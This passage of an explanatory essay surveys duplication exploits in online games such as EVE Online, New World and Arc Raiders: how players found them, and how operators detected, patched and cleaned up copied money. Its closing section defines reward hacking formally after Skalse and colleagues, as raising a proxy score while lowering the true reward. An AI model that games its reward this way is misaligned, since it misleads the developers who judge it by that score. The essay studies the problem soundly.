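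Michi does not explain exactly what went wrong inside the transfer, but a simple example shows how a bulk operation can create goods. Suppose a warehouse holds 100 barrels, and the code for moving one batch correctly rejects any request for more. A programmer then adds a feature that accepts a list of batches. It checks each entry against the starting stock but doesn't check the total, so two entries of 80 barrels both pass. The code delivers 160 barrels and, because stock can't fall below zero, records the warehouse as empty.

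In Prosperous Universe, the attackers turned duplicated fuel into money by selling it to a market maker, a trader that the game's software controls. By the time the attacks ended, the market maker had created roughly 10 billion AIC, one of the game's currencies. The market maker was meant to buy fuel, so this money came from an authorised faucet, as it does when a player sells a copied sword to a shopkeeper. Much of the money never reached other players, because Michi deleted the attackers' accounts with their balances still in them, and the money supply rose less than the developers had expected.

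Michi fixed the transfer feature on Monday but soon heard that somebody was trading enormous amounts of fuel. The company responsible was only a few minutes old, so it could not have made its fuel before the repair; the attacker had a second method. The attacker struck again early on Wednesday and also used the proceeds to buy up goods on other markets. Michi eventually reproduced the second method by working through the game's stored record of events. It involved ship flights, and brand-new companies could use it.

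### Two records of one fact

In June 2001, players of the original RuneScape found they could log in to the same character twice. They killed the second copy and picked up its belongings, according to the RuneScape Classic Wiki's *Glitch* page. The game should have kept one record of what the character owned, but it kept two, and one could change without the other.

In each of the other faults, the software also holds two records that should agree, and it keeps running when they don't.

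| Fault | What the records should agree on | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-atomic transfer | Whether Ann paid Ben | Ben's saved balance, after the payment | Ann's saved balance, before it |
| Race condition | How much is in the account | The balance a request read earlier | The balance stored now |
| Number overflow | How much gold the seller listed | 6,000,000,000, used for the refund | 1,705,032,704, used for the deduction |
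| Trust in the client | What the player owns | The server's record | The client's message |
| Bulk transfer | How many barrels moved | The 160 barrels delivered | The 100 barrels removed |

Final Fantasy XIV is an imperfect fit because its server soon overwrote its own record with the client's, so the two matched again but were both wrong. The barrels are imaginary. Prosperous Universe belongs in the same row only if its fuel appeared in a similar way.

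This structure helps explain why many of these faults appear just after an update. A programmer who changes how the game handles one record can easily overlook another that depends on it. Blizzard's patch let sellers list more gold, but the code that deducted the gold could still handle only the old amounts. Final Fantasy XIV had just relaunched on new code and Neopets had just moved to new servers when their faults appeared.

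But players also look hardest at whatever is new, and operators have had years to repair the faults that players found in older code. New code could therefore account for most discoveries even if it were no worse than the old code was at the same age. Old code is not always safe either. Jagex dealt with players who crashed RuneScape's worlds in both 2020 and 2021, and did not blame a recent update.

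Trading features create more ways for records to disagree. A simple payment changes two balances, perhaps on different servers. An auction adds a third place, where gold is held until it sells, and programmers have to handle auctions that sell, expire or end early. Diablo III's players duplicated gold by cancelling auctions, which sellers normally do less often than completing them. Known cases may overrepresent trading features, because a copied item that nobody can sell attracts less effort and less publicity.

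Stackable goods, which a game stores as a quantity and not as separate objects, are easier to copy in bulk and harder to trace. A faulty operation that copies a sword produces one extra sword, while the same operation on a stack can produce as much as the stack holds. Each valuable Neopets item apparently has its own identification number. Lois, a player who wrote in a newsgroup about an earlier outbreak of copying there, had heard that copies had the same number as the original, so staff could search for repeats. That method would work for any game that numbers its items, but not for gold, because a balance of 10 billion contains no serial numbers.

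## How long players took to find the exploits

In April 2014, two weeks after the fantasy game The Elder Scrolls Online launched, news sites disagreed about how long players had been copying items. Game Informer's *Bethesda Offers Statement Regarding Item Duping Bug In The Elder Scrolls Online* (2014) quoted the publisher's statement, which began "Yesterday, we identified an item duping bug". *ESO Patch 1.04 Nixing Game-Breaking Item Dupe Bug* (Parreno, 2014) said the bug had been well known for a week. GamesRadar's *Has The Elder Scrolls Online's duping bug doomed its economy?* put the copying at two weeks or more, and some players remembered hearing about the bug the previous autumn.

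All of these could be true, because they refer to different moments. The history of an exploit has five dates: when the operator ships the fault, when somebody first finds it, when it becomes widely known, when the operator notices it, and when the operator fixes it. The search inference is about how fast players search, and only the gap between the first two dates measures that. The later gaps depend on whether players talk about the exploit and whether staff understand what players tell them.

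### The Elder Scrolls Online

The fault was in the guild bank, which is storage shared by a group of players. According to GameSpot's *The Elder Scrolls Online players discover serious item duping exploit*, players copied stacks of materials by depositing them there, then sold the copies to shopkeepers for gold. A player wrote in Tamriel Gold Goblin's *Duplication Bug Hits The Elder Scrolls Onine* (2014) that the favourites were rare crafting materials that stack up to 100. The exploit was simple enough to do by accident.

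The game launched on 4 April. A Reddit post then brought the bug to general attention, and the studio, ZeniMax Online Studios, closed the guild banks early on Friday 18 April. The studio later wrote that it had released a repaired version that evening. That was about a day after the studio says it identified the bug.

The date of the first discovery is much less certain. PC Gamer's *The Elder Scrolls Online item duplication bug forces Zenimax to shut down* cites a saved copy of a deleted forum thread, in which users traced the bug to the test weekends before launch or to the previous autumn, and said they had reported it many times. Tamriel Gold Goblin dates the first report to February. These people were recalling events after the bug had become famous, but a fault that players can trigger by accident would very probably have turned up during months of testing.

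The blogger suggested that so few people heard about it because fewer people were playing and testers had signed a confidentiality agreement, though the blogger no longer had a copy and wasn't sure of its terms. The blogger also thought the studio had prioritized more widespread bugs. If so, "identified" in the official statement means the day somebody who could act on the bug understood it, possibly two months after the first report.

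### Gold cloning in Ultima Online

An obscure server fault in Ultima Online let players clone certain items, chiefly gold and reagents (the ingredients of magic spells). Simpson wrote that the programmers discovered the cheat quickly but took a long time to fix it, and that counterfeiting was rampant for the first several months. He also mentioned "various loopholes", so the programmers may have had several faults to repair.

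Simpson did not say when players first found the exploit, but some may have found it before the game went on sale. According to MeinMMO's *MMORPG developer proudly tells how he once burned down the houses*, Tim Cotten, who played the game in 1997 and later joined its staff, has written that testers found a way to duplicate items and kept it secret so they could profit at launch. Cotten didn't work on the game at the time, and the testers may have used a different fault from the one Simpson described.

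Cotten saw duplication himself. Ultima Codex quotes him recalling two strangers who ran back and forth across a server border near the town of Cove. As they crossed, one dropped a chest and the other tried to pick it up, and they repeated this until each had a copy of the chest and its contents. They celebrated in text above their heads that any passer-by could read.

Simpson estimated that news of such a trick reached every subscriber within hours. This was a general judgement, not a measurement, but he had some reason for it. A web search for the game's name found almost 8,000 pages, most of them by fans, and some described the game's workings so well that its developers consulted them.

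The worst of the duplication was probably over after about three months. Koster recalled that gold held steady at about 200 pieces to the dollar from then on, which would be hard to explain if players could still create unlimited gold. The early discovery also limited the damage, because Origin had opened only a few copies of the game world by then, and the copies it opened after the repairs escaped the hyperinflation.

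Simpson drew a general rule from this experience and called it "Hacker's Law": "exploits will always be found faster than fixes." He blamed the shortage of programmers who could repair the server.

### Four years in EVE Online

A case in EVE Online took much longer. On 24 November 2004 its operator, CCP Games, introduced starbases, structures in which players turn materials mined from moons into more valuable ones. A bug let some players make the valuable materials from nothing, and CCP did not recognise it until December 2008.

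CCP Lilith (2009) published the company's explanation in *War makes thieves and peace hangs them*. A starbase has reactors, which convert materials, and silos, which store them. Every hour, software called the control tower works through the production chain and checks that each reactor has its ingredients, and the reactor records that it is producing. A silo then collects the output of any reactor whose record shows that it was producing in the previous hour.

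To save computing time, the programmers made the control tower skip any reactor with nothing linked to it, since a reactor without ingredients could not run. But a player could run a reactor normally for a few hours and then cut its links. The tower then skipped the reactor, which was still recorded as producing, so the silo kept adding an hour's output every hour.

Two players contacted customer support about the bug in late October 2005, eleven months after the release, and a third did so in October 2007. Staff treated each report as a malfunction affecting only that player. One of the 2005 players filed a bug report, which the company closed because its testers could not reproduce the problem.

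Meanwhile, a few groups of players used the bug on a small scale and kept it to themselves. Demand for the materials rose after a change to the game in late 2006, which made large operations worth the cost of running starbases. By December 2008, 232 reactors in 178 starbases were producing free materials. Seven corporations (EVE Online's term for player-run companies) owned them all. CCP estimated the total profit at 6 to 12 trillion ISK.

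The growth did not look suspicious, because honest trade in the same materials was growing too. Egan (2008) also reports in *CCP Games on the extent and impact of EVE's starbase exploit* that the players used most of their free materials in their own factories or traded them outside the open market. Checking the money supply would not have helped either, because sales between players do not change it.

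CCP discovered the exploiters only through another player's report. The report arrived on 2 December 2008, but nobody at CCP acted on it for five days, according to *Update regarding the Starbase exploit* (Svarthol, 2008). By 11 December the company had destroyed the starbases and banned more than 70 accounts. Its programmers had developed a fix before they searched the database for offenders, so the fix took at most four days.

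CCP then had to work out when the exploit had begun. On 14 December its economist could confirm use only since March 2008. Five days later, CCP had used older backups to trace it back to January. In its final account, in February 2009, CCP accepted that small-scale use went back further. A banned player had claimed on a forum that the exploit had run for four years, which proved more accurate than the first official date.

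### Comparing the cases

Other exploits lasted hours or days. PC Gamer's *New Diablo 3 patch goes live, brings with it gold duping bug* reports that players found and used the auction-house bug within 18 hours of the patch. In New World, Amazon's 2021 online game, players found over a weekend that they could copy furniture and other items, and Amazon suspended the whole economy, according to PC Gamer's *Amazon Games switches off New World's entire economy*.

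Shea (2006) recorded exactly when an exploit became available in EverQuest, the predecessor of EverQuest II. The servers reopened after maintenance at 11:42 on the morning of 18 January 2006 with a shopkeeper meant only for testers, who sold extremely rare crafting materials for almost nothing. Within two hours, players had bought so many that market prices were falling. The exploit was a pricing error rather than duplication, and nobody had to search for it, so the two hours mainly measure how quickly word spread among players.

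In the table, "known" means a source gives the times, and "estimated" means the interval is based on recollection or on working backwards from other dates.

| Case | Shipped to first found | Found to widely known | Found to noticed by operator | Noticed to fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultima Online gold cloning, 1997 | Unknown | Estimated: hours, unless testers hid it | Estimated: short | Estimated: up to several months | Simpson |
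| Ultima Online price loop, 2003 | Estimated: days | Estimated: days | Unknown | Unknown | Slashdot |
| EVE Online starbases, 2004–2008 | Estimated: 11 months at most | Estimated: 3 years or more | Estimated: 3 years or more | Estimated: 4 days at most | CCP Lilith |
| EverQuest II, 2005 | Unknown | Unknown | Estimated: about a day | Unknown | Slashdot |
| EverQuest testers' shop, 2006 | Known: under 2 hours | Known: under 2 hours | Estimated: hours | Estimated: hours | Shea |
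| Diablo III, 2013 | Known: under 18 hours | Known: under 18 hours | Known: under 18 hours | Known: within a day | PC Gamer |
| The Elder Scrolls Online, 2014 | Unknown | Estimated: 2 months or more | Estimated: 2 months or more | Known: about a day | PC Gamer |
| Neopets, 2014 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Estimated: 4 days | Irpan |
| New World, 2021 | Unknown | Estimated: days | Estimated: days | Unknown | PC Gamer |

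Hacker's Law is more interesting if it means that players need less time to find a fault than programmers need to repair it. If it means only that discovery comes before repair, it can hardly fail, because a fault repaired before any player finds it leaves no exploit to record. Gold cloning fits the first meaning, and so does a later duplication bug in EverQuest. MeinMMO's *The economy of a large, old MMORPG is currently being destroyed* reports that players had known about that bug for more than a week and that a first repair failed to stop it.

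EVE Online probably doesn't fit the law. The repair took four days at most, so the law would hold only if somebody had found the bug in the first few days after the bug's release in 2004. This is possible, but CCP found no sign of it. Simpson's explanation, a shortage of programmers, also doesn't account for the long delays in EVE Online and The Elder Scrolls Online. Programmers repaired both faults quickly once they understood them. If the testers' recollections are right, both companies had received reports long before then.

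### A simple model of the search

A short calculation shows why a crowd can find an obscure fault quickly. Suppose that N players each try a unusual things a day, such as dropping a chest while crossing a border. Each attempt has the same small chance, p, of triggering the fault. The crowd then triggers it N × a × p times a day on average, so the expected time to the first discovery, in days, is

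T = 1 / (N × a × p)

Suppose 100,000 players each make 50 attempts a day, and each attempt has a one in ten million chance of finding the fault. Together they make 5 million attempts a day, which gives an average of 0.5 discoveries a day and an expected time to first discovery, T, of two days. The chance that nobody has found the fault after t days is e^(−t/T), which falls to about 5% after six days.

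A test with 1,000 equally adventurous players would take 200 days on average to find the fault, and a 30-day test would have only a 14% chance of finding it. Careful testing before launch can therefore miss a fault that paying players find in the first week.

These inputs are invented, and nobody knows p for an undiscovered fault. The model is more useful for proportions, such as that a tenth as many players will take ten times as long to find the same fault. N must also count only players who could attempt the exploit. In EVE Online, only players with access to a starbase could cut a reactor's links. Blizzard said that few Diablo III players had the billions of gold needed to use the auction-house bug, according to MCV's *Diablo III auction house fixed, illicit profits heading to charity*.

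Yet players found the Diablo III bug in less than a day. The main thing the model leaves out is that players don't try things at random. Someone who reads that the maximum stack of gold has just grown tenfold may well wonder what happens to a very large sum, and their chance of finding the bug is far better than one in ten million. Eyjólfur Gudmundsson, who was CCP's economist, studied fisheries before he studied games. In Game Economist Cast's *Internet Spaceships Are Serious Business* (2023), he recalled that fishermen responded to new regulations with boats that made no sense to a ship designer but worked and stayed within the rules. He thought gamers were good at the same thing.

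Some players also study the software directly. The hacker known as Manfred used a debugger, a tool for inspecting and changing a running program. Most of the faults he found in 20 years were very similar, so experience with one game improved his chances of finding faults in the next. Players also share what they learn, so many others can build on a trick that only partly works.

Other omissions make the model overestimate how quickly a crowd finds exploits. If 100,000 players follow the same popular guide, they repeat one attempt instead of making 100,000 different ones. A player can also trigger a fault without seeing its value. The people who contacted CCP in 2005 may have thought their reactors were simply broken.

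Players who find a fault also may not report it. If one finder in ten tells the operator, the expected time to the first report in the example rises from two days to 20. By then, an average of nine other people will have found the fault without reporting it.

### Why exploiters keep quiet

A player who sells copied goods earns money until the operator repairs the fault, so he has a reason to keep it secret. Manfred, who made his living this way, told Vice's *For 20 Years, This Man Has Survived Entirely by Hacking Online Games* that he had found more than 100 faults, unknown to the public, in more than 20 games. In Dark Age of Camelot, he could log out and back in without the server noticing, which cloned his character and its valuables. He said he made money from this for twelve years.

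The twelve years are Manfred's own claim. He also showed the reporter a video he had recorded, in which he gave himself more than 18 quintillion units of currency in another game, WildStar. He valued it at $397 trillion at the going exchange rate, but he could have sold only a tiny part of it because other players wanted to buy far less. A player who can already create more currency than he can sell gains nothing by sharing the exploit, since the people he told would compete with him and attract attention.

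Once an exploit is widely known, the operator usually hears about it quickly. When players were copying items in RuneScape in November 2003, the game's operator, Jagex, received more than 600 messages within a couple of hours, according to its repair notice, *Item bug fix* (2003). People who hear about an exploit at this stage know that it won't last, so they hurry. Many of the EverQuest players who bought from the testers' shop expected the operator to undo their purchases, so they took as much as they could and quickly passed it to friends or to their other characters.

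An honest player can publicize an exploit to get it fixed. The Elder Scrolls Online blogger, who did not condone teaching people to exploit the game, conceded that "sometimes a demonstration gets the ball rolling." It doesn't always work. According to the Old School RuneScape Wiki, a content creator publicly described in November 2019 how to duplicate items by crashing the game's servers. Jagex was still banning people for doing this in 2021, though those players may have used a different method to crash the servers.

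### The exploits missing from the record

Players who find an exploit can profit by keeping it secret, so the known cases are a poor sample. Manfred told Vice that his hacks went largely unnoticed until he had retired and gave a talk about them. The exception was Shadowbane, where he and other hackers caused chaos that Wired reported in 2003. If nobody had written to CCP in December 2008, the EVE Online row would be missing from the table, and the remaining cases would make operators look much quicker to notice a fault.

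Faults that players never found are missing too, and they would have the longest discovery times. Suppose a game ships with ten faults, and players find four in the first week and never find the other six. Anyone who studies the known exploits will conclude that players find faults within a week, although they never found most of the faults in that game. Faults that staff quietly repaired before players found them are also missing.

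Even among the public cases, a fault is easiest to date when players find it straight after an update, as in Diablo III. If it surfaces years later, somebody has to search old code and backups to date it, as CCP did, and few companies publish the results. The precisely known discovery times are therefore likely to be short. Small cases also attract little notice. ZeniMax gave half a sentence to its fix for a second, much smaller duplication bug, which involved in-game emails.

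For these reasons, we can't estimate a typical discovery time from the record. An operator could measure it by planting harmless faults on known dates and logging every use of them. The results would include faults that nobody found and faults that players found but kept to themselves.

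## How operators detected, patched and cleaned up

When players copy money, the operator must notice the copying (detection), stop the copies from spreading (containment), correct the faulty code (repair), and decide what to do about the copied money and the people who hold it (restitution). These jobs usually overlap, and a mistake in one can make the others harder.

### Detection

By April 2004, the staff of Star Wars Galaxies had noticed from the game's currency records that drains were destroying more credits than faucets created. This should have made credits scarce and bankrupted some players. But credits had not become scarce, Koster wrote, so the staff concluded that much of the currency must be counterfeit. They looked for a duplication bug and found one.

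An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose a game has 10 billion credits on 1 January. In the next six months its faucets create 12 billion and its drains destroy 15 billion, which should leave 7 billion. The staff add up every account and find 11 billion. Writing C for the copied credits, in billions:

C = M₁ − M₀ − F + D = 11 − 10 − 12 + 15 = 4

The 4 billion includes any copied credits that players have already spent at the drains.

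Koster mentioned only the flows and the fact that players weren't running short, so the staff may not have counted the whole supply at first. In the example, they would then have known that the game had a deficit of 3 billion credits but not how many credits were copies. The deficit could also have had a harmless explanation, because players with large savings can spend more than they earn for months before anybody runs short. The staff confirmed that duplication was the cause when they found the bug.

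Slow copying can be hard to distinguish from errors in the records. If the logs misstate the net flow by about 2 million credits on a typical day, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, a player who copies 1 million a day won't stand out. Over 30 days, the random errors partly cancel, and their typical total is 2 million × √30, or about 11 million, while the copies add up to 30 million. A monthly comparison can therefore catch copying that a daily one misses. Errors that always run in the same direction, such as those caused by an unlogged faucet, will not cancel.

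A conservation check on money also misses price loops, as in Habitat, and copied goods that players sell to one another, as in EVE Online. When it finds a gap, it doesn't identify the players responsible.

Koster's colleagues watched for large changes in individual players' wealth, which he called "often, but not always" a sign of cheating. A sudden change is more informative than a large balance. Most credits belonged to a few players, and the richest on one server, Bria, were billionaires, so an alert for every large fortune would have flagged many successful merchants. A player who duplicates money can avoid a check on sudden wealth by spreading the money over many accounts or keeping it in goods.

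In August 2005, EverQuest II players copied enough money to increase the supply by a fifth in about 24 hours. The game's several automatic alarms "all went off on Saturday," a Sony employee named Kramer said in a report quoted by Slashdot. The alarms detected the extra money but not the fault that produced it. A Slashdot reader said the fault was in the broker, the system through which players sold items to each other, and that players had described problems with it on the game's forums months earlier.

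The same reader wrote that the operator had banned many accounts for having too much money for their level, and that many guilds lost their bank characters as a result. This is one player's report, but the mistake would be easy to make. A guild may store its shared money on a spare character that, like a copier's, has little experience and a lot of gold.

### Containment

Shutting down the game is the most thorough way to contain an exploit. EverQuest II's operator shut down all its servers on 7 August, according to the Slashdot reader. After that, it enabled the broker only for short periods, until someone noticed the bug was still there.

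Amazon tried a narrower measure in New World, blocking transfers of wealth between players while leaving the game running. It had to do this twice within about two weeks.

In October 2021, a new feature for moving characters between servers in New World led to a gold duplication bug. PCGamesN's *New World character transfers are on hold* reports that a few characters stopped saving properly after they moved. If one of them sent gold to another player and logged out, the server saved the recipient's new balance but not the sender's, so the sender still had the gold after logging back in. Amazon briefly thought it had fixed the bug, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *New World character transfers paused due to gold duping glitch*, but the problem continued as more players moved. Amazon then suspended moves between servers, as *New World Temporarily Terminates Server Transfer Due to Gold Dupe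 Exploit* (Kicevski, 2021) reported on 21 October.

At the end of the month, players found that New World's chat box would run code. They first used this to post pictures of sausages, and later to throw other players out of the game. Kotaku Australia reported that they then found code that made the game wrongly register an item that completed a quest. The game paid the quest's gold reward each time they ran the code. Amazon disabled all gold transfers on 1 November, according to Dot Esports.

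By the next day players had another exploit. Guilds in New World, called companies, can own towns and pay to upgrade them. PC Gamer's *Players are accidentally triggering New World's latest gold duplication exploit* reports that when a player tried to buy an upgrade with the company's money, the game added the price to the company's treasury instead of deducting it. The upgrade did not happen, so the player could press the button again.

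Amazon's response to the first exploit very probably caused this one, though accounts differ on which part of the response was at fault. PC Gamer and TechRaptor say the transfer freeze caused it. Rock Paper Shotgun's *New World turns wealth and character transfers back on*, which draws on Amazon's explanation, blames a fix Amazon released after the freeze. The extra gold may have come from refunds. If the game blocked the payment for an upgrade but still ran the code that refunds a company when an upgrade fails, each attempt would return gold the company had never paid. Amazon did not publish that level of detail, but a refund would explain both the growing treasury and the missing upgrade.

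Amazon was threatening to ban people for duplicating gold, but players could trigger the new exploit by doing their ordinary duties. One player, thinking the button wasn't working, had pressed it about ten times and asked on the forum whether the company's "fake gold" would get its members into trouble. Another wrote that they were "now nervous to take 2 steps in the game".

Amazon fixed the upgrade bug and restored trading in its next hotfix (a small, urgent update), probably on 2 November. In mid-November, players learned to copy furniture and trophies. Amazon removed instructions that a player had posted on its forum, according to Inven Global, and froze transfers again. It lifted the second freeze on 16 November, as GameSpot's *Amazon Has Banned More Than 1,200 New World Cheaters Following Economy Shutdowns* (2021) reports.

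The freezes also stopped honest trade. According to SlashGear's *Amazon's New World Just Had A Dire 24 Hours*, players could not buy each other's goods at the trading posts or give gold to their companies for town projects. Players still had bills to pay during the freezes. Amazon promised unspecified compensation, which Dot Esports thought might go to companies that had fallen behind on their territory taxes.

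Waiting also causes harm. A player of the action game Last Epoch complained on its forums that the operator had halted trade "way too late", after an exploit had run all weekend and ruined market prices. Trades during the delay also pass copied money to new owners, which makes it harder to recover.

Delaying a fix does less harm if the operator already plans to erase everything. While testing the online fantasy game Corepunk before its release, the developers quickly developed a fix for some duplication bugs but held it back when they saw what players were doing, according to MMOBomb's *Combat Needs Work, So Corepunk Is Delaying Wipe*. They were about to wipe the test servers, so the copies would not last.

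### Repair

In the survival game Dune: Awakening, players posted a new way to copy items less than a day after the developer, Funcom, fixed an earlier one. GamesRadar+'s *Dune: Awakening hoarders swiftly discover a second item duping glitch* reports that the new method also repaired the copied equipment, which made it more valuable. The person who posted it on Reddit seemed to want Funcom to fix it, but moderators removed the post.

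Players probably needed more than a day to find the second method. Somebody may have known it for weeks and had no reason to publish it while an easier method worked. The quick replacement is therefore weak evidence of how fast players search, but it is a good reason for operators to expect a second exploit when they close the first.

Embark Studios has repeatedly had to patch duplication exploits in Arc Raiders, a shooter in which players collect equipment during a round and keep it if they escape. *Patch Notes 1.12.0* (Embark Studios, 2026), from 20 January, lists fixes for an item duplication exploit and an ammunition duplication exploit. On 10 February, *Arc Raiders devs rush to fix duplication exploit* (Lewis, 2026) reported that a streamer had shown more than 140,000 people a glitch that produced unlimited grenades. A patch that day did not stop the duplication. Embark released a hotfix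 the next day, according to *ARC Raiders Update on February 11 Removes Infinite Ammo Glitch* (Co, 2026).

In April, Embark released an emergency update days after version 1.23.0. VICE's *Arc Raiders Emergency Update Fixes Duplication Glitch and Major Exploits* quotes a player who thought it was about the seventh attempt to stop duplication. Another hotfix on 21 April dealt with a new version of the exploit that copied items in a player's storage, according to FRVR's *Arc Raiders devs release 1.25.0 hotfix to stop constant duplication exploits* (2026).

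In June, Embark announced that it would use Denuvo's anti-cheat software to detect exploits sooner. After another patch, Bardhan (2026) hoped that the problem was over in *Arc Raiders dupe glitches might finally be dead after Embark squashes them*, published on 24 June. Embark had to release the next duplication fix 15 days later, on 9 July, bringing the total to at least six rounds of fixes in 170 days. There may have been more, since GamesRadar+ guessed in *I'm starting to lose track of Arc Raiders dupes at this point* that the July exploit "must be a double-digit" one.

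Some of these exploits may have had a common cause. In *An Update on Recent Exploits and Corrective Actions* (2026), Embark attributed the early February exploits to "a design flaw on our part". If programmers block one way of using a flaw without fixing it, players can look for another. But the later methods were not obviously related. The early April exploit reportedly used a third-party program and let players copy equipment around the end of a round, while the July exploit depended on dropping items with careful timing, which sounds like a race condition. Different methods can exploit the same flaw, so these descriptions don't show whether the exploits had a common cause.

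The EverQuest duplication bug that the first patch failed to fix was in the tradeskill depot, which stores players' crafting materials. The episode probably happened between March 2024 and March 2025, because MeinMMO described the game, released in March 1999, as 25 years old. Players used the copied goods to get huge amounts of platinum, the game's money. The price of a Krono, an item that pays for playing time, rose from 65,000 platinum to 2 million, about 31 times as much.

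A hotfix can be worth releasing even if players soon get around it, because it blocks the method that most people know and the next one may be harder to use. But operators would be wrong to assume the first fix solved the problem and stop looking at the code that made the exploit possible.

### Restitution

Patching a duplication bug stops players from making new copies but leaves the old ones in the game. Operators have a commercial reason to remove the old copies. In *Does a virtual economy affect player retention?*, Koster called it well established that duplication shortens how long people keep playing.

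EverQuest II's operator traced the copied money and had deleted most of it by the Sunday after the alarms. The copying had increased the money supply by a fifth, so if all the copies had remained and nothing else had changed, prices would eventually have risen by about 20%. Because the operator deleted most of the copies within about a day, players had little time to spend them.

Amazon, which operates New World, also relied on its transaction records. It told players it had removed more than 80% of the value of copied coins and items on 2 November and 98% of the remainder by 15 November. If both percentages apply to the same copies, less than 0.4% of the value was left. Amazon acknowledged that the items it missed at first had "continued to hurt" players, especially those pursuing the best equipment.

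Tracing becomes harder once people mix copied money with their own. Suppose Ben has 300 gold, receives 700 copied gold from Ann and pays Cara 500 for a sword. Gold pieces are interchangeable, so the staff can't tell from the records which ones Cara received. If they assume Ben spent the copied gold first, all 500 of Cara's gold is copied. If they assume he spent his own first, only 200 of it is. If they assume he spent both in proportion to what he had, 350 is. After several more trades, the choice of rule can decide who loses money.

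Honest recipients like Cara also pose a problem. If the staff take the copied gold, she loses both the sword and the payment for it. They could return the sword, but Ben may already have sold it. If they let her keep the gold, it stays in the money supply. One participant in the Last Epoch discussion pointed out that this is unfair to everybody who did not happen to sell something to an exploiter, since they now have much less gold than those who did.

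Some players try to make tracing harder. EverQuest players gave away platinum and Krono to make the exploit harder for the operator to reverse, according to a YouTuber cited by MeinMMO. In New World, PCGamesN reports, people sent rivals as much gold as they could in the hope that Amazon would ban the recipients. Holding copied gold is therefore poor evidence that a player copied it. Amazon could calculate how much false coin each company had received from the upgrade bug, so it could remove the coin without treating companies that had triggered the bug by accident as cheats.

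A rollback removes duplicated items without the operator having to trace them. Corepunk's developer, Artificial Core, used one in 2026 after patch 0.96 changed crafting so that players could use better recipes to make standard items several times over. This let them duplicate items, particularly with certain alchemy recipes. MMOHuts' *Corepunk rolls back servers after duping exploit tied to patch 0.96* reports that the studio fixed the exploits and then returned the servers to their state before the patch, so everyone lost the progress they had made since.

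The amount of play a rollback erases depends on how many people were playing and for how long, and hardly at all on how many cheated. If 100,000 people each play for two hours a day, going back three days erases 600,000 hours of play. The operator of Neverwinter, another fantasy game, faced the same choice in 2013 after an exploit reportedly found in a closed test became public late on a Saturday night. According to GameSkinny's *Exploits, Downtime, and a Rollback*, players were copying a currency they could exchange for the one the publisher sold for real money. Each hour the publisher waited added to the legitimate play that a rollback would undo.

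In January 2006, after players had bought rare materials from a shop meant for testers, EverQuest's operator tried to limit the loss by rolling back only the buyers' characters and those connected to them by later trades. It estimated that these made up less than 1% of all characters. Many of the affected players had done nothing more unusual than accept a tip for casting a spell or buy gems at the market, and they lost up to two days of progress.

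A partial rollback can also undo only one side of a trade. Suppose Ann gives Ben a rare stone after the last save. If the operator restores only Ben's account to that save, neither of them has the stone. An EverQuest player lost an irreplaceable item this way and had to ask customer service to return it. If the operator restores only Ann's account, both of them have the stone, so the rollback has duplicated it.

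Bans and suspensions punish copiers but don't necessarily remove copies that other players have acquired. In February 2026 Embark suspended Arc Raiders players in severe cases, warned them in minor ones, and removed coins gained from the exploits. It spent about a week checking reports against its data and separating accidents from repeated, intentional abuse. Embark took similar action in July. PC Games' *ARC Raiders räumt die Tresore von Cheatern leer* (2026) reports that copiers lost their copied coins and items whether or not Embark banned them.

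Honest Arc Raiders players could acquire copied items without trading, because they found large numbers of blueprints and rubber ducks on opponents they had defeated. Embark said that players who had unknowingly received a few copied items might get a warning, according to GamesRadar+. A warning is mild, but it still implies that the recipient did something wrong.

Even careful staff sometimes punish the wrong people. In December 2011 EverQuest's operator suspended more than 700 accounts after introducing new anti-cheating code, which was not specific to duplication. The operator later acknowledged on the game's website that it might have suspended a small number of them by mistake. It restored those accounts, apologised and gave their owners extra playing time.

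The staff of Star Wars Galaxies used a gentler method for the copied money they could not trace. They first banned many of the people involved and removed trillions of credits from holding accounts and middlemen. Then they let the drains keep destroying more credits than the faucets created until the money supply reached a level they were comfortable with. In the earlier example, if the staff had removed 3 of the 4 billion copied credits, the same deficit of half a billion a month would have removed the remaining billion in two months.

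Operators can use drains such as vehicle maintenance and insurance to remove duplicated money without accusing players or erasing their progress. But honest players pay these charges too, and players who have already bought houses with duplicated money keep the houses. The drains also work only after operators patch the exploit, because until then players can replace the money as fast as the drains remove it.

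### Preventing the next exploit

Cleaning up takes a lot of work and is usually incomplete, so operators have good reason to prevent copying or at least make copies easy to find. An atomic transaction would have prevented New World's first exploit. Refunds need to be atomic too, so that a company gets back the price of a failed upgrade only if the game actually took it.

Unique identifiers reportedly let Neopets staff search for copied items, and they can also prevent some copying. If a database rejects duplicate identifiers, many copying methods fail immediately. Identifiers don't help if a faulty operation creates a second item and gives it a new number. Comparing items' properties is a less reliable way to find copies. Last Epoch's developers explained in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Last Epoch developers would appreciate it if you’d stop committing forgery, please* that a legitimate feature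 can produce up to 12 copies of the same item, so two identical items there may both be genuine.

Server-side checks address exploits like New World's chat code. Before granting a quest reward, the server should confirm from its own records that the player has the required item and hasn't already received the reward, regardless of what the player's machine reports. RPG Site's *New World's wealth transfer options are still disabled due to exploits* attributes some of the game's duplication to packet manipulation, in which players alter the messages their machines send. The server can reject altered messages by making these checks itself.

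Operators can also limit how far copies spread. Amazon began requiring New World accounts to be 72 hours old before they could trade gold. The rule was aimed at gold sellers, but it also slows anyone moving copied gold through new accounts. Embark built an auction house for Arc Raiders but decided not to include it, so a player with a thousand copied weapons has no central market to sell them in. These restrictions inconvenience honest players, even in games where nobody is copying anything.

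Complete logs help with detection and restitution if they record the actual change to each balance. A log that records only the change the code was supposed to make can repeat the code's mistake. In Diablo III, for example, such a log would have shown 6 billion gold leaving a seller's account when only 1.7 billion had left. Recording the balance before and after each change would have exposed the difference on the first auction.

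## Reward hacking defined, and compared with duplicated money

An operator can tell whether gold is duplicated by checking what each faucet was set to pay. Reward hacking is harder to identify because it depends on what the developers wanted, which they may never have written down.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They assumed that what the developers want is itself a kind of reward, which they called the true reward. Nobody has to be able to calculate it. Write True(π) for the average true reward that a policy π earns in a rollout, and Proxy(π) for the average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

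Proxy(π′) > Proxy(π) and True(π′) < True(π)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score but makes the result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, which means that raising the score never makes the result worse.

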